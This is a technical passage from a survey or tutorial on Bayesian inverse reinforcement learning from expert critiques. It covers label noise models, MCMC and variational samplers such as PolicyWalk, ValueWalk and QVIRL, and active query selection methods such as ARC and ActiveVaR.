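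Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, used expectation maximisation to give each demonstrated action its own α between 0 and 1. Their prior puts most values close to 1 but allows a few near 0, where the action hardly affects the reward. In simulated grids, they made 10% of the trajectories unreliable and gave each trajectory a single α. Their method recovered the reward more accurately than Ramachandran and Amir's and was better at identifying the unreliable trajectories. They also used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, and about 10% of the training trips were detours or had no passenger. Their model predicted held-out passenger trips better than the standard method did. A separate α for each label needs this much data, because a single label on a pair is little evidence of whether that label is reliable.

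With outside information about each label, α can be set separately for each one. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how likely each human preference was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered α for the suspect ones. In their main test, three out of four simulated preferences favoured the biased answer. A language model trained with the adjusted values gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for every fixed value they tried. No single α could have helped much, because lowering it weakens correct and biased labels alike and leaves the biased majority in place. But where the judging model was little better than chance at spotting a bias, adjusting α improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

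### Which choice suits which data

| Data | Choice |
|---|---|
| Labels from a program that knows the true reward | High α, no flip rate |
| A few dozen labels from one person | Fixed moderate α, e of about 0.1 |
| Hundreds of labels with scattered slips | Priors on α and e, inferred with the reward |
| Many trajectories, a few from unreliable people | One α per trajectory, by expectation maximisation |
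| Several experts or kinds of feedback | One e per expert, one α per kind of feedback |
| Many labels wrong in the same direction | Outside information, or a better question |

With a few dozen labels, the user can set α from the smallest difference in value that the expert should notice. If the goal is worth 1 and the expert should prefer the better of two actions by ten to one when they differ by 0.05, α is ln(10)/0.05, or about 46. The flip rate then covers mistakes unrelated to value. Rerunning the inference with α halved and doubled tests whether the recommended policy depends on this choice. If it does, the labels aren't enough to determine the policy, and collecting more will help more than fine-tuning α.

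Feedback from several sources can be modelled with one shared reward and a different α for each source. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for demonstrations given before and after the robot asks a person to attend to features they had neglected. It assumes high rationality for those features in the later demonstrations and low rationality for the rest.

The flip rate e shouldn't be used to explain away disagreements that follow a pattern. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of two crystals had the more promising electronic structure. They estimated that about 5% of 3,504 training labels were reversed, but 21% of the votes disagreed with a standard numerical score. When ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals, 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed with each other less often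 than they would have if their errors around the score were independent. The experts shared a criterion that the score left out. In a critique project, the same pattern would point to a missing feature, and raising e would hide it.

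## Computing the posterior over rewards

With three candidate reward functions, or even a thousand, a program can compute the posterior exactly from Bayes' rule. This is not feasible when every state has its own unknown reward. Even with only ten possible values per cell, an eight-by-eight grid has 10⁶⁴ possible reward functions. The program can instead sample reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability and average them to approximate the posterior mean.

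The usual way to draw such a sample is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends more time at more probable rewards. At each step the program proposes a move to another reward. Under the Metropolis rule, it always accepts a more probable reward, and it accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the proposed reward's posterior divided by the current reward's. P(D) cancels in that ratio, so the program doesn't have to compute it by summing over all the rewards.

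### PolicyWalk

Every proposed reward needs new Q-values, and computing them means solving the planning problem again. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward and reusing it where possible. It moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Start at a random reward R and compute an optimal policy π for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward R′ at random, such as one that differs by δ in a single state.
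3. Compute the Q-values under R′ for an agent that follows the old policy π after its first action.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, π is not optimal for R′, so re-plan, starting from π.
5. Move to R′ with probability min{1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)}, and otherwise stay at R.
6. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

Step 3 takes little computation because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. Raising one cell's reward by δ changes each state's value by an amount that depends only on δ and on how often and how soon the policy visits that cell. Re-planning is usually quick too, since the new policy tends to differ from the old one in only a few states.

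For example, suppose the carpet's reward c is the only unknown in the carpet room, with a uniform prior and steps of 0.05. The labels are "T is good" and "C is bad", and α is 10. The walk is at c = −0.05, where crossing is optimal. If the program proposes c = −0.10, crossing has a Q-value of 0.72 under the old policy and going round has 0.729. Going round is now better, so the program re-plans. The likelihood rises from 0.173 to 0.258, so the program accepts the move. If the program instead proposes c = 0, crossing remains optimal and it doesn't need to re-plan. The likelihood falls from 0.173 to 0.111, so the program accepts the move with probability 0.64.

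The likelihood in step 5 accounts for bad labels without any change to the walk itself. This likelihood uses the Q-values of every action in each labelled state.

### The 2007 convergence theorem

Early samples from a random walk depend on where it started. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, provided the largest possible reward, Rmax, is no more than a constant divided by N.

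The constant in the theorem can be enormous. The proof uses a general result about random walks on functions that are nearly concave, meaning roughly that they have a single hump. The number of steps it gives includes the factor e^(2β), where β limits how far the logarithm of the posterior departs from concavity. The proof sets β = 2αN·Rmax/(1−γ). With α = 10, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, β is 200, and the factor is more than 10¹⁷³. The theorem therefore describes how the number of steps grows with the number of states, but a user can't work out from it how long to run the program. Shrinking the rewards and raising α to compensate doesn't help, because β depends on their product.

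The proof also treats the normaliser as a constant, so the theorem as it stands does not cover the softmax probability p of a good label or the probability 1 − p of a bad one.

The following original, unpublished argument can close the gap. If Rmax is a constant divided by N, all the Q-values lie in a band whose width also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The log probability of each label, good or bad, can then vary between rewards by at most a constant divided by N, so the total over N labels can vary by at most a constant. The log probability also changes at a limited rate as the reward changes. The general result requires these two properties, so the number of steps still grows as N², though with an even larger constant.

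In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) object that the theorem does not apply when there are infinitely many states and quickly becomes vacuous for large finite approximations. In practice, users have to judge convergence from the samples.

### Rejected proposals count too

Cui and Niekum's sampler is a modified PolicyWalk that re-plans at every proposal instead of first testing the old policy. This adds little computation, because planning stops after one round if it starts from an optimal policy. The printed algorithm computes the Q-values before it re-plans, so an implementation should recompute them whenever the policy changes. Cui and Niekum keep only every 20th sample because neighbouring samples are very similar, which leaves 600 rewards from a chain of 12,000.

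A more serious fault in the printed algorithm is that it stores a reward and advances its counter only when it accepts a proposal. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* sets out the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, in which the chain stays at its current state after a rejection, so the current reward must be stored again. The walk seldom leaves a highly probable reward, so without these repeats the sample gives that reward too little weight.

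*Jump Markov Chains and Rejection-Free Metropolis Algorithms* (Rosenthal, Dote and colleagues, 2019) works out the effect of leaving out repeats. Each state then appears in proportion to its correct probability multiplied by its escape probability, the chance that the next step leaves it. In the carpet room example, suppose the program proposes each of the other two rewards half the time. From R2, it accepts a proposed move to R1 one time in six and a proposed move to R3 one time in three, so R2's escape probability is ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.25.

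| Candidate reward | Correct posterior | Escape probability | Share when only acceptances count |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, carpet harmless | 0.11 | 1 | 0.25 |
| R2, carpet to be avoided | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| R3, flat | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

R2 is three times as probable as the flat reward, but the faulty sample contains equal numbers of both. Collecting more labels makes this worse. If further labels raised the probability of R2 to 0.98 and left R1 and R3 with 0.01 each, the faulty sample would still contain all three in equal numbers. Keeping only every 20th sample doesn't help either, because it removes the same fraction of each reward.

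The error is small when the program accepts nearly every proposal, as it does with very small steps. However, Rosenthal and colleagues note that an efficient Metropolis algorithm may reject more than three quarters of its proposals. Cui and Niekum's own code may differ from the printed version, but a program written from the paper should store the current reward R and advance the counter after every proposal, accepted or not. The printed line stores the proposal R′ and has to be changed to store R, or the sample would include rejected rewards. The program could instead store each reward once, with the number of steps the walk stayed there. Rosenthal and colleagues prove that averages weighted by these counts converge to the correct values.

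### The mean reward or the most probable one

A robot needs one policy, so the program has to turn its sample of rewards into a decision. Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging the sampled rewards and following the optimal policy for the average. They prove that this policy minimises the expected policy loss over the posterior. The proof has three steps:

1. For a fixed policy π, the vector of state values is V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and T^π contains the transition probabilities under π. The values are therefore linear in R.
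2. Because of this linearity, the average value of π over all the sampled rewards equals its value under the average reward. The optimal policy for the average reward thus has the highest average value in every state.
3. Policy loss is the optimal value minus the value of π. The optimal value doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest average value also has the lowest average loss.

The argument works only when the losses in different states are added or averaged, but the theorem is stated for every norm, that is, for many ways of combining those losses into one number. If the norm squares the losses first, for example, the result also depends on whether large losses in different states occur under the same reward, which can't be determined from the mean reward.

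After the two labels in the carpet room, the mean reward is 0.78 for the goal and −0.67 for the carpet. Under this reward, going round the carpet is worth 0.57 and crossing it is worth 0.03, so the robot goes round. The most probable reward, R2, leads to the same choice.

The most probable reward and the mean reward can lead to different actions when one mistake loses much more reward than the other. Suppose the posterior gives R1 a probability of 0.6 and R2 a probability of 0.4. A robot that follows the most probable reward, R1, crosses the carpet. Under the mean reward, the carpet is worth −0.4, so crossing is worth 0.45 and going round is worth 0.729, and the robot goes round. Going round has an expected loss of only 0.6 × 0.081 = 0.05, compared with 0.4 × 0.819 = 0.33 for crossing. The mean is the better guide here because it includes the penalty for crossing under R2.

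Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward instead of the posterior mean, because the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the expert's behaviour, and the optimal policy for the mean may contradict that behaviour too. In their example, a chain of five states has rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action usually moves the agent right, and the other returns it to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. The learner has to infer only the two end rewards, yet under the optimal policy for its posterior mean, an agent at the left end stays there. The optimal policy for the most probable reward is the same as the expert's.

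Part of the trouble comes from the prior. Choi and Kim centred it on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, but also restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. This truncation moves the prior means to 0.47 and 0.54, so the learner starts with a mean reward that makes the two ends almost equally good. The true rewards are still the most probable under the prior. A user who relies on the mean should therefore calculate the prior mean after applying any limits, and check that the optimal policy for that mean is reasonable.

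The most probable reward also did better than the posterior mean in most of Choi and Kim's larger experiments. They compared the two estimates in grids of 576 and 1,024 cells with between 36 and 256 unknown weights. With a Gaussian prior that matched the true weights, the most probable reward led to a lower policy loss in all four comparisons, though the differences were mostly small. With a uniform prior, it led to a lower loss in three of the four, but the mean was closer to the true weights in all four. In a car-racing task, a driver who liked high speed took 20 steps on average to reach the goal. The policy from the most probable reward took 25 steps, and the one from the mean took 33.

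The most probable reward is also quicker to find, because the program can follow the posterior's gradient instead of sampling. This search may stop at a local maximum. Ramachandran and Amir point out that these posteriors usually have several peaks, in which case a single peak represents the distribution poorly. It is worth computing the policies from both estimates. If they differ, the user can average each policy's loss over the sampled rewards, and a large loss for either one shows which question still needs more labels.

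### ValueWalk: sampling values instead of rewards

Solving the planning problem thousands of times limits PolicyWalk to small environments. Going from Q-values back to rewards is much easier. If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, the Bellman equation gives it directly:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_b Q(s′,b)

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) present a sampler called ValueWalk in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It proposes a set of Q-values, computes the likelihood from them and derives the reward only to evaluate the prior. It multiplies the prior by a determinant that corrects for the change from rewards to Q-values, though leaving out the determinant hardly changed the samples.

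When rewards depend only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value V(s) for each state. Suppose it proposes a value of 1 for the goal and −0.1 for the carpet in the carpet room. The carpet's reward must then be −0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1, as in R2. ValueWalk computes this reward without planning.

ValueWalk can also compute the gradient of the posterior, which shows how to change the values to make them more probable. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this gradient to propose distant rewards that the program is still likely to accept. Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, the time needed to gain as much information as one independent sample gives. They also tried PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to separate the two sources of speed.

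| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18.4 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Using gradients speeds it up by a factor of 13, and sampling values by a further factor of 24. In the nine-state grid, the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

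Bad labels are easy to add because the program already has every Q-value needed to compute 1 − p(s,a), and the gradient remains simple. The derivative of a bad label's log probability with respect to Q(s,a) is −αp(s,a), so the label has little effect once a candidate reward gives the action a low probability.

The shape of the posterior would change, however, because the log of a softmax probability is concave in the Q-values but the log of 1 − p is not. C can be bad because T is better or because W is better. If the prior favours C, the label can leave two separate peaks, one for each explanation, and a walk that follows gradients may stay on one. Good labels in the same state help prevent this.

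ValueWalk is less suitable when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. An eight-by-eight grid with eight features has 64 state values but only eight unknown weights, so almost any set of values ValueWalk proposes implies a reward that no choice of weights can produce. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ValueWalk in environments where each state had its own random reward, but used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a structured environment. PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is probably the better starting point for Cui and Niekum's feature-based grids.

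*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) also avoids recomputing Q-values. It estimates the likelihood from earlier tasks, so the user needs demonstrations and known rewards for those tasks.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation problem. The user chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and a program adjusts the mean and variance until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. This is usually much faster, but the result can only have a shape that the family includes.

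#### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and the other gives a single estimate of each Q-value. The program maximises the sum of three terms:

- the log softmax probability of the expert's actions, computed from the estimated Q-values;
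- minus the divergence between the reward distribution and the prior;
- λ times the log probability, under the reward distribution, of the reward that the Q-values imply.

The λ term keeps the two networks consistent, so the program never has to solve the planning problem separately. AVRIL also needs no model of the dynamics, which suits medical records, where nobody can experiment on patients. Chan and van der Schaar report that, on intensive-care data, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the comparison methods.

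AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are much less reliable. Because it has only one estimate of each Q-value, the λ term ties the rewards to that estimate and makes their variance too small. In a nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that with λ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty disappeared, and with λ at 0.1, the result was almost the same as the prior.

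To add a bad label, the program would replace ln p with ln(1 − p) in the first term. The λ term would also have to change. AVRIL calculates the implied reward as Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the expert took next. In a critique, the robot chose a′, so it may be a mistake. The program should therefore use the highest Q-value in s′. Otherwise, a mistake in s′ would make the implied reward for the current state too high.

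#### Q-based variational inference

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's use of Q-values. QVIRL fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the rewards from the Bellman equation. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it by taking the maximum of two actions' Q-values at a time and replacing each result with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

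They tested the method on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. In the table, a return of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 100 to the optimal policy.

| Method | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | States with the true reward in the 90% interval | Return of the policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
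| ValueWalk | 0 | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL was far too confident, since its intervals contained the true reward in far fewer than the roughly 90% of states they should have. Bajgar and colleagues chose the value of λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten separate grids, so a careless choice of λ does not explain the overconfidence. The same research group developed both ValueWalk and QVIRL, so an independent comparison would be useful.

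QVIRL is less accurate than ValueWalk about unlikely but very bad outcomes. With policies chosen to do well in the worst 10% of cases under the posterior, the return in those cases was 62 for ValueWalk and 50 for QVIRL. A user who wants a cautious robot in a small environment therefore has good reason to prefer a sampling method like ValueWalk. For larger problems, QVIRL may be the only practical choice. Outside the Atari games, each QVIRL run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, whereas ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on similar control tasks. QVIRL also learned to play Pong from screen images in about 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

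QVIRL's objective can include bad labels without a new approximation. The method scores a demonstrated action by its softmax probability p, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. A bad label has probability 1 − p, and the average of 1 − p is exactly one minus the average of p. QVIRL's formula for the average of p has the form 1/(1 + S), where S is a sum over the other actions, so the program can compute the probability of a bad label as S/(1 + S), without subtracting from 1.

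The Gaussian shape is a greater limitation. If a bad label leaves the posterior with two peaks, a Gaussian must either cover only one or spread across both and put too much probability on the values between them. The published tests of AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL used only demonstrations. Before relying on QVIRL for critiques, a user should therefore compare it with a sampler on a small grid, using a realistic mix of good and bad labels.

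### Checking the samples

A single chain that appears to have converged may be stuck on one peak of the posterior. This is a particular risk at α = 200, where a reward that makes one labelled action worse by 0.1 can lower the likelihood by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. A good check is to run at least four chains from widely separated starting rewards, discard the early part of each and see whether the remaining samples agree.

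The standard measure of agreement, R̂, compares variation between chains with variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, and Bajgar and colleagues obtained values of at most 1.01 for every reward in their nine-state grid. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show that the traditional R̂ can miss failures when a chain has extreme values or the chains differ in spread. They recommend a version based on the ranks of the samples, along with plots of how each chain's samples rank among all the samples. If the chains mix well, each one has about the same share of low, middle and high ranks.

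These checks are useful for the probability that each action is good and the value of the recommended policy, as well as for the rewards. Many different rewards can predict the same labels, and a chain may take a long time to explore them all. If the chains give different estimates of the carpet's reward but all lead to the robot going round it, the sample may be good enough to choose a route but not to describe what the owner values.

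The precision of the results depends on the number of effective samples. If the posterior probability of R2 is 0.67, an estimate from 600 independent samples has a standard error of about 0.02. If the 600 samples are so correlated that they are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the standard error is about 0.07. Samplers that use gradients usually need far fewer steps for the same precision. In the nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with ValueWalk and a million with the original PolicyWalk.

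Testing the sampler on a problem small enough to solve exactly can reveal a programming error that affects every chain. With the three carpet rewards and the labels "T is good" and "C is bad", a correct sampler should return R1, R2 and R3 in proportions close to 0.11, 0.67 and 0.22. Comparing the chains with each other can't reveal such an error. If every chain leaves out rejected proposals, for example, they will agree on the wrong distribution. Running the sampler without labels to check that it returns the prior won't reveal this error either if the prior is uniform, because the program then accepts every proposal within the limits.

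## Choosing which trajectories to have labelled and when to stop

An expert may only have time for ten or twenty critiques, so it matters which trajectories the robot shows. The robot can use the posterior to choose them. A label for a step is most useful when some likely rewards predict "good" and others predict "bad", because the expert's answer will teach the robot almost nothing if they all predict the same label.

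### How ARC scores a label

Cui and Niekum call their method Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC). It scores a possible question by how much the answer should change the posterior. The measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities P with the old probabilities Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_R P(R) ln [P(R) / Q(R)]

The divergence is zero if the label changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Learning for certain which of three equally probable rewards is true gives a divergence of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

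A surprising answer changes the posterior a great deal, but it is also unlikely. If the learner is 99% sure that an action is good, for example, a bad label would overturn its beliefs, but it will probably never get one. ARC therefore weights each possible change by the probability of the label that would cause it:

G(s,a) = P(good) × D(after good‖now) + P(bad) × D(after bad‖now)

P(good) is the softmax probability p(s,a) averaged over the current posterior.

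In the carpet room, suppose R1, R2 and R3 each have a probability of one third and α is 10. Crossing the carpet (C) has a probability of 0.529 under R1, 0.0002 under R2 and 0.333 under R3, so P(good) is 0.288. A good label would almost eliminate R2 and change the posterior by 0.430 nats, while a bad label would change it by only 0.047 nats. The expected change is therefore 0.288 × 0.430 + 0.712 × 0.047, or 0.157 nats.

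| Action to label | P(good) | Unpredictability of the label (entropy, nats) | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, cross the carpet | 0.288 | 0.600 | 0.157 |
| T, go round by the tiles | 0.414 | 0.678 | 0.074 |
| W, wait | 0.298 | 0.609 | 0.005 |

A label on C is worth about twice as much as one on T, and a label on W is worth almost nothing. The label on W is about equally hard to predict under all three rewards, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. A learner that always asked about the least predictable label would choose T first and C last. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that asks a crowd for feedback on only its most uncertain state-action pairs after each episode. Such a rule can waste questions if "uncertain" just means that the answer is hard to predict.

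The ranking also depends on the likelihood. With α = 200 and a flip rate of 0.1, labels on C and T are worth 0.253 nats each, and a label on W is worth 0.049.

### From single labels to a trajectory

ARC shows the expert a whole trajectory, but there are too many possible trajectories to score them all. With four actions and eight steps, each starting cell has 65,536 action sequences. Building a trajectory by adding the most informative action at each step would be faster, but Cui and Niekum point out that the robot might then move back and forth between two cells, which is hard for a person to judge. They instead sample rewards from the posterior and generate candidate trajectories by following the optimal policy for each one, so every candidate makes sense under some reward.

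ARC scores the steps of a candidate in order. After scoring each step, it adds that step's most likely label to the data as if the expert had given it. This avoids counting the same information twice when a trajectory crosses several similar cells. Later scores rest on more guesses, so ARC multiplies each step's score by 0.9 once for every step before it. The first step counts in full and the eighth counts for 48%. The robot shows the trajectory with the highest total.

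In the carpet room, R1 produces a trajectory across the carpet and R2 produces one that goes around it on the tiles. If the robot can only move forwards after leaving S, the later labels carry no information, so ARC shows the crossing.

The paper's printed algorithm weights each divergence using the unnormalised posterior after the label, but the formula in the text correctly uses the current posterior. The method is also very slow because it runs two new Markov chains for every step of every candidate trajectory. With chains of 12,000 samples, scoring one eight-step trajectory means solving 192,000 planning problems.

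#### Scoring without new chains

Most of that work is unnecessary. The weighted sum of divergences equals the mutual information between the label and the reward, which a program can calculate from the samples it already has:

G(s,a) = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The averages are over the sampled rewards. The first term measures how unpredictable the label is, and the second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the learner knew the true reward. For C, the difference is 0.600 − 0.443 = 0.157 nats, as before.

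*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same identity to choose where an expert should demonstrate. Applying it to critiques is new here and has not been tested experimentally. An eight-step trajectory has only 256 possible critiques, so a program can compute the probability of each one under every sampled reward, and from these the expected information of the whole critique. The program then doesn't need the guessed labels or the discount of 0.9.

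### How well ARC did

Cui and Niekum first illustrated the idea in a five-by-five grid with five kinds of cell. The learner started with two demonstrations and a policy loss of 60%. It then queried one action at a time, and the loss fell to 32%, 28%, 24% and finally 0%. The queries tended to involve kinds of cell the learner had not yet encountered.

The same run shows that the scores are poor forecasts of the information gained. The expected information rose from 4.3 for the first query to 5.3 for the fourth, but the last query lowered the entropy of the reward distribution only from 151.7 to 150.4. That was still enough to remove the remaining 24% of policy loss. The scores are therefore better for ranking queries within a round than for deciding when to stop.

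The main tests used 100 random eight-by-eight grids for each feature count (8, 16, 32 and 48), with a discount factor of 0.95. Cui and Niekum compared ARC with a method that showed randomly chosen trajectories and with Lopes and colleagues' active sampling, which collects the correct action in the states where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain under the posterior. In each round, ARC and the random method received a critique of up to eight steps, while active sampling received demonstrations in eight separate states.

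Active sampling at first learned more per round than ARC. After four rounds, ARC's policy loss was about midway between active sampling's and the random method's. After twelve rounds, it was very close to active sampling's, and lower in the grids with fewer features. Cui and Niekum explain that ARC predicts the expert's labels only as well as its current posterior allows, and that the posterior becomes accurate sooner in simple grids.

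ARC did better than both per unit of labelling effort. Cui and Niekum counted one unit for each division point, label or demonstration, and a tenth of a unit for repeating an earlier one. With about two division points in an eight-step trajectory, a critique takes two units for the divisions and perhaps two or three more for labelling the segments, while eight new demonstrations take eight units.

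This result depends heavily on how effort is counted. The count assumes that finding the point where a trajectory goes wrong takes no more effort than choosing one action, and it leaves out the time spent watching. A program that knew the true reward supplied every label, so no person did either task, and every label was correct except in the separate noise test. A team that plans to use ARC should time a few people on both tasks before relying on this comparison.

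In the object-placing task, the robot had 32 features and no initial demonstrations, so its first query was random. By the second and third queries, it mostly showed movements near the most valuable positions, where it could learn which features mattered most. After about five rounds, ARC had lower policy loss and lower entropy over rewards than the other two methods. The entropy for active sampling rose again after seven rounds, which Cui and Niekum attribute to the states with several equally good actions.

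The random grids produced few scattered mistakes, but a real task might produce more. If the trajectories contain too many short segments, Cui and Niekum suggest subtracting a penalty from the score each time the predicted label changes.

### Showing the riskiest part of the current policy

ARC tries to learn about the reward, whether or not the information would change what the robot does. Brown and colleagues designed ActiveVaR to look for places where the robot's current policy might be badly wrong. It works in four steps:

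1. Find the most probable reward so far and its optimal policy.
2. For each possible starting state and each sampled reward, compute how much value this policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses for each state and take the one that 95% of them do not exceed. This is the 95% value-at-risk, a plausible worst case.
4. Start the robot in the state with the largest value-at-risk, let it follow its current policy, and ask for a critique.

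The program needs no new chains to choose the question, since it already has the sampled rewards and their Q-values. Brown and colleagues compared it with ARC in eight-by-eight grids with 48 features and eight-step trajectories. ActiveVaR learned less per critique than ARC but took 0.0101 seconds to choose each one, compared with 865.7 seconds for ARC. That is a factor of about 86,000, much more than the "three orders of magnitude" in their conclusion. (The random method took 0.0015 seconds, which is too short to include updating the posterior, so these times probably cover only the choice of question.)

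ActiveVaR did only slightly better than choosing trajectories at random in these grids. Brown and colleagues think this is because every cell had features and rewards, so almost any trajectory was informative. ActiveVaR's advantage was much larger in grids they built with few rewards and few informative starting states. In a test with a barrier, where the learner asked for demonstrations, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

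The carpet room shows why ActiveVaR can learn less from each critique than ARC. After the label "T is good", R2 is the most probable reward, so the robot's policy is to go round. ActiveVaR shows the robot going round again, and another independent label on T would yield 0.077 nats. ARC shows the robot crossing the carpet, and a label on that trajectory would yield 0.183 nats.

With only one place to start, repeated labels can also make the robot stop asking too soon. Going round loses 0.081 if R1 is true, and R1 still has a probability of 0.19, so the 95% value-at-risk is 0.081. If the expert marks T as good twice more and the program counts each label as new evidence, the probability of R1 falls to 0.04 and the value-at-risk drops to zero. The robot then stops asking, although the expert has only repeated one opinion and nobody has judged the carpet. Keeping one factor per state-action pair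 prevents this. The program should then skip trajectories whose steps all have labels, or it would keep showing the same one.

### Deciding when to stop

ActiveVaR stops when the largest value-at-risk over all starting states falls below a threshold. A threshold in raw reward units is hard to choose, so Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss from each starting state by the optimal value from that state. A user can then ask for a policy that is probably within, say, 5% of the best.

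In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) divide the loss by the difference in value between the optimal policy and one that acts at random. In a world that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves this measure unchanged, but it changes the loss divided by the optimal value.

The two measures can differ widely. If R1 is true, always going round loses 0.081 out of an optimal value of 0.81, or 10%. But a robot that chose at random at S would earn 0.733 on average, slightly more than the 0.729 from going round, so the loss on Trinh and colleagues' measure is 105%. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the owner cares about the lost reward or about how much the robot has learned. Under the flat reward R3, both measures divide zero by zero, so a program should set the loss to zero.

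#### Allowing for a limited sample

A small sample can make the estimated value-at-risk too low. Trinh and colleagues correct for this with the binomial distribution. Each independent sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95% value-at-risk, which lets them calculate which of the sorted losses to use as an upper bound. With 100 samples, the 99th smallest loss is an upper bound with 95% confidence. With fewer than 59, even the largest loss does not reach that confidence. These figures apply only to independent samples, so a chain of correlated rewards has to be longer.

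Tests of the bound have been encouraging when the learner had the right model. Trinh and colleagues used five-by-five grids with four features and a simulated expert that always chose an optimal action. Within five or six demonstrations, the bound was close to zero and, in almost every grid, above the true loss. Brown and colleagues simulated a robot learning where to put a vase and a spoon on a table. Over 100 trials, the 95% value-at-risk gave an accurate upper bound on the worst placement error in 200 test arrangements.

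The rule can fail if the model of the expert is wrong, because it relies on the posterior. The taxi-driver learner described earlier assigned more probability to the wrong rewards as it saw more trips, so stopping at a low value-at-risk would have been too early. Before stopping, it is worth checking that the model also predicts held-out labels well. Trinh and colleagues compared their method with one that used a similar check, stopping when the learned policy matched every held-out demonstration, and with another that stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations in a row. A stable policy is weak evidence by itself, since the recent questions may just have been uninformative.

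ARC has no stopping rule. A user could stop when no candidate trajectory offers much information, but there may still be uncertainty that labels from the current room cannot resolve.

### Active methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods choose where an expert should demonstrate, and the same ideas apply to critiques. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes learning the reward from learning a good policy. Its Reward-EIG method chooses the starting state with the most expected information about the reward. PAC-EIG targets information about whether the current policy's actions are optimal, nearly optimal or clearly wrong. If the robot has already learned to avoid the carpet, Reward-EIG may still request a demonstration to find out how bad the carpet is, but PAC-EIG will not.

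The paper gives examples in which older methods choose the wrong query. In one, active sampling must choose between two states. In the first, the best action is known, but its reward could be 5 or 7. In the second, it is unclear which action is better. Active sampling queries the first state because the exact action probabilities are more uncertain there, even though the answer could not improve the policy.

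A 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park has a more serious problem because it looks for trajectories along which the expert's actions are hard to predict. In a grid with a "jail" cell that the robot can never leave, every action in the jail is equally good, so the expert's choice there is as unpredictable as possible. The method queried the jail every time and learned nothing. Both new methods found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

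The paper objects less strongly to ActiveVaR. A state can have a high value-at-risk because of a decision further along the route, in which case asking for a single action in that state misses the important decision. A critique largely avoids this problem if the trajectory is long enough to reach that decision.

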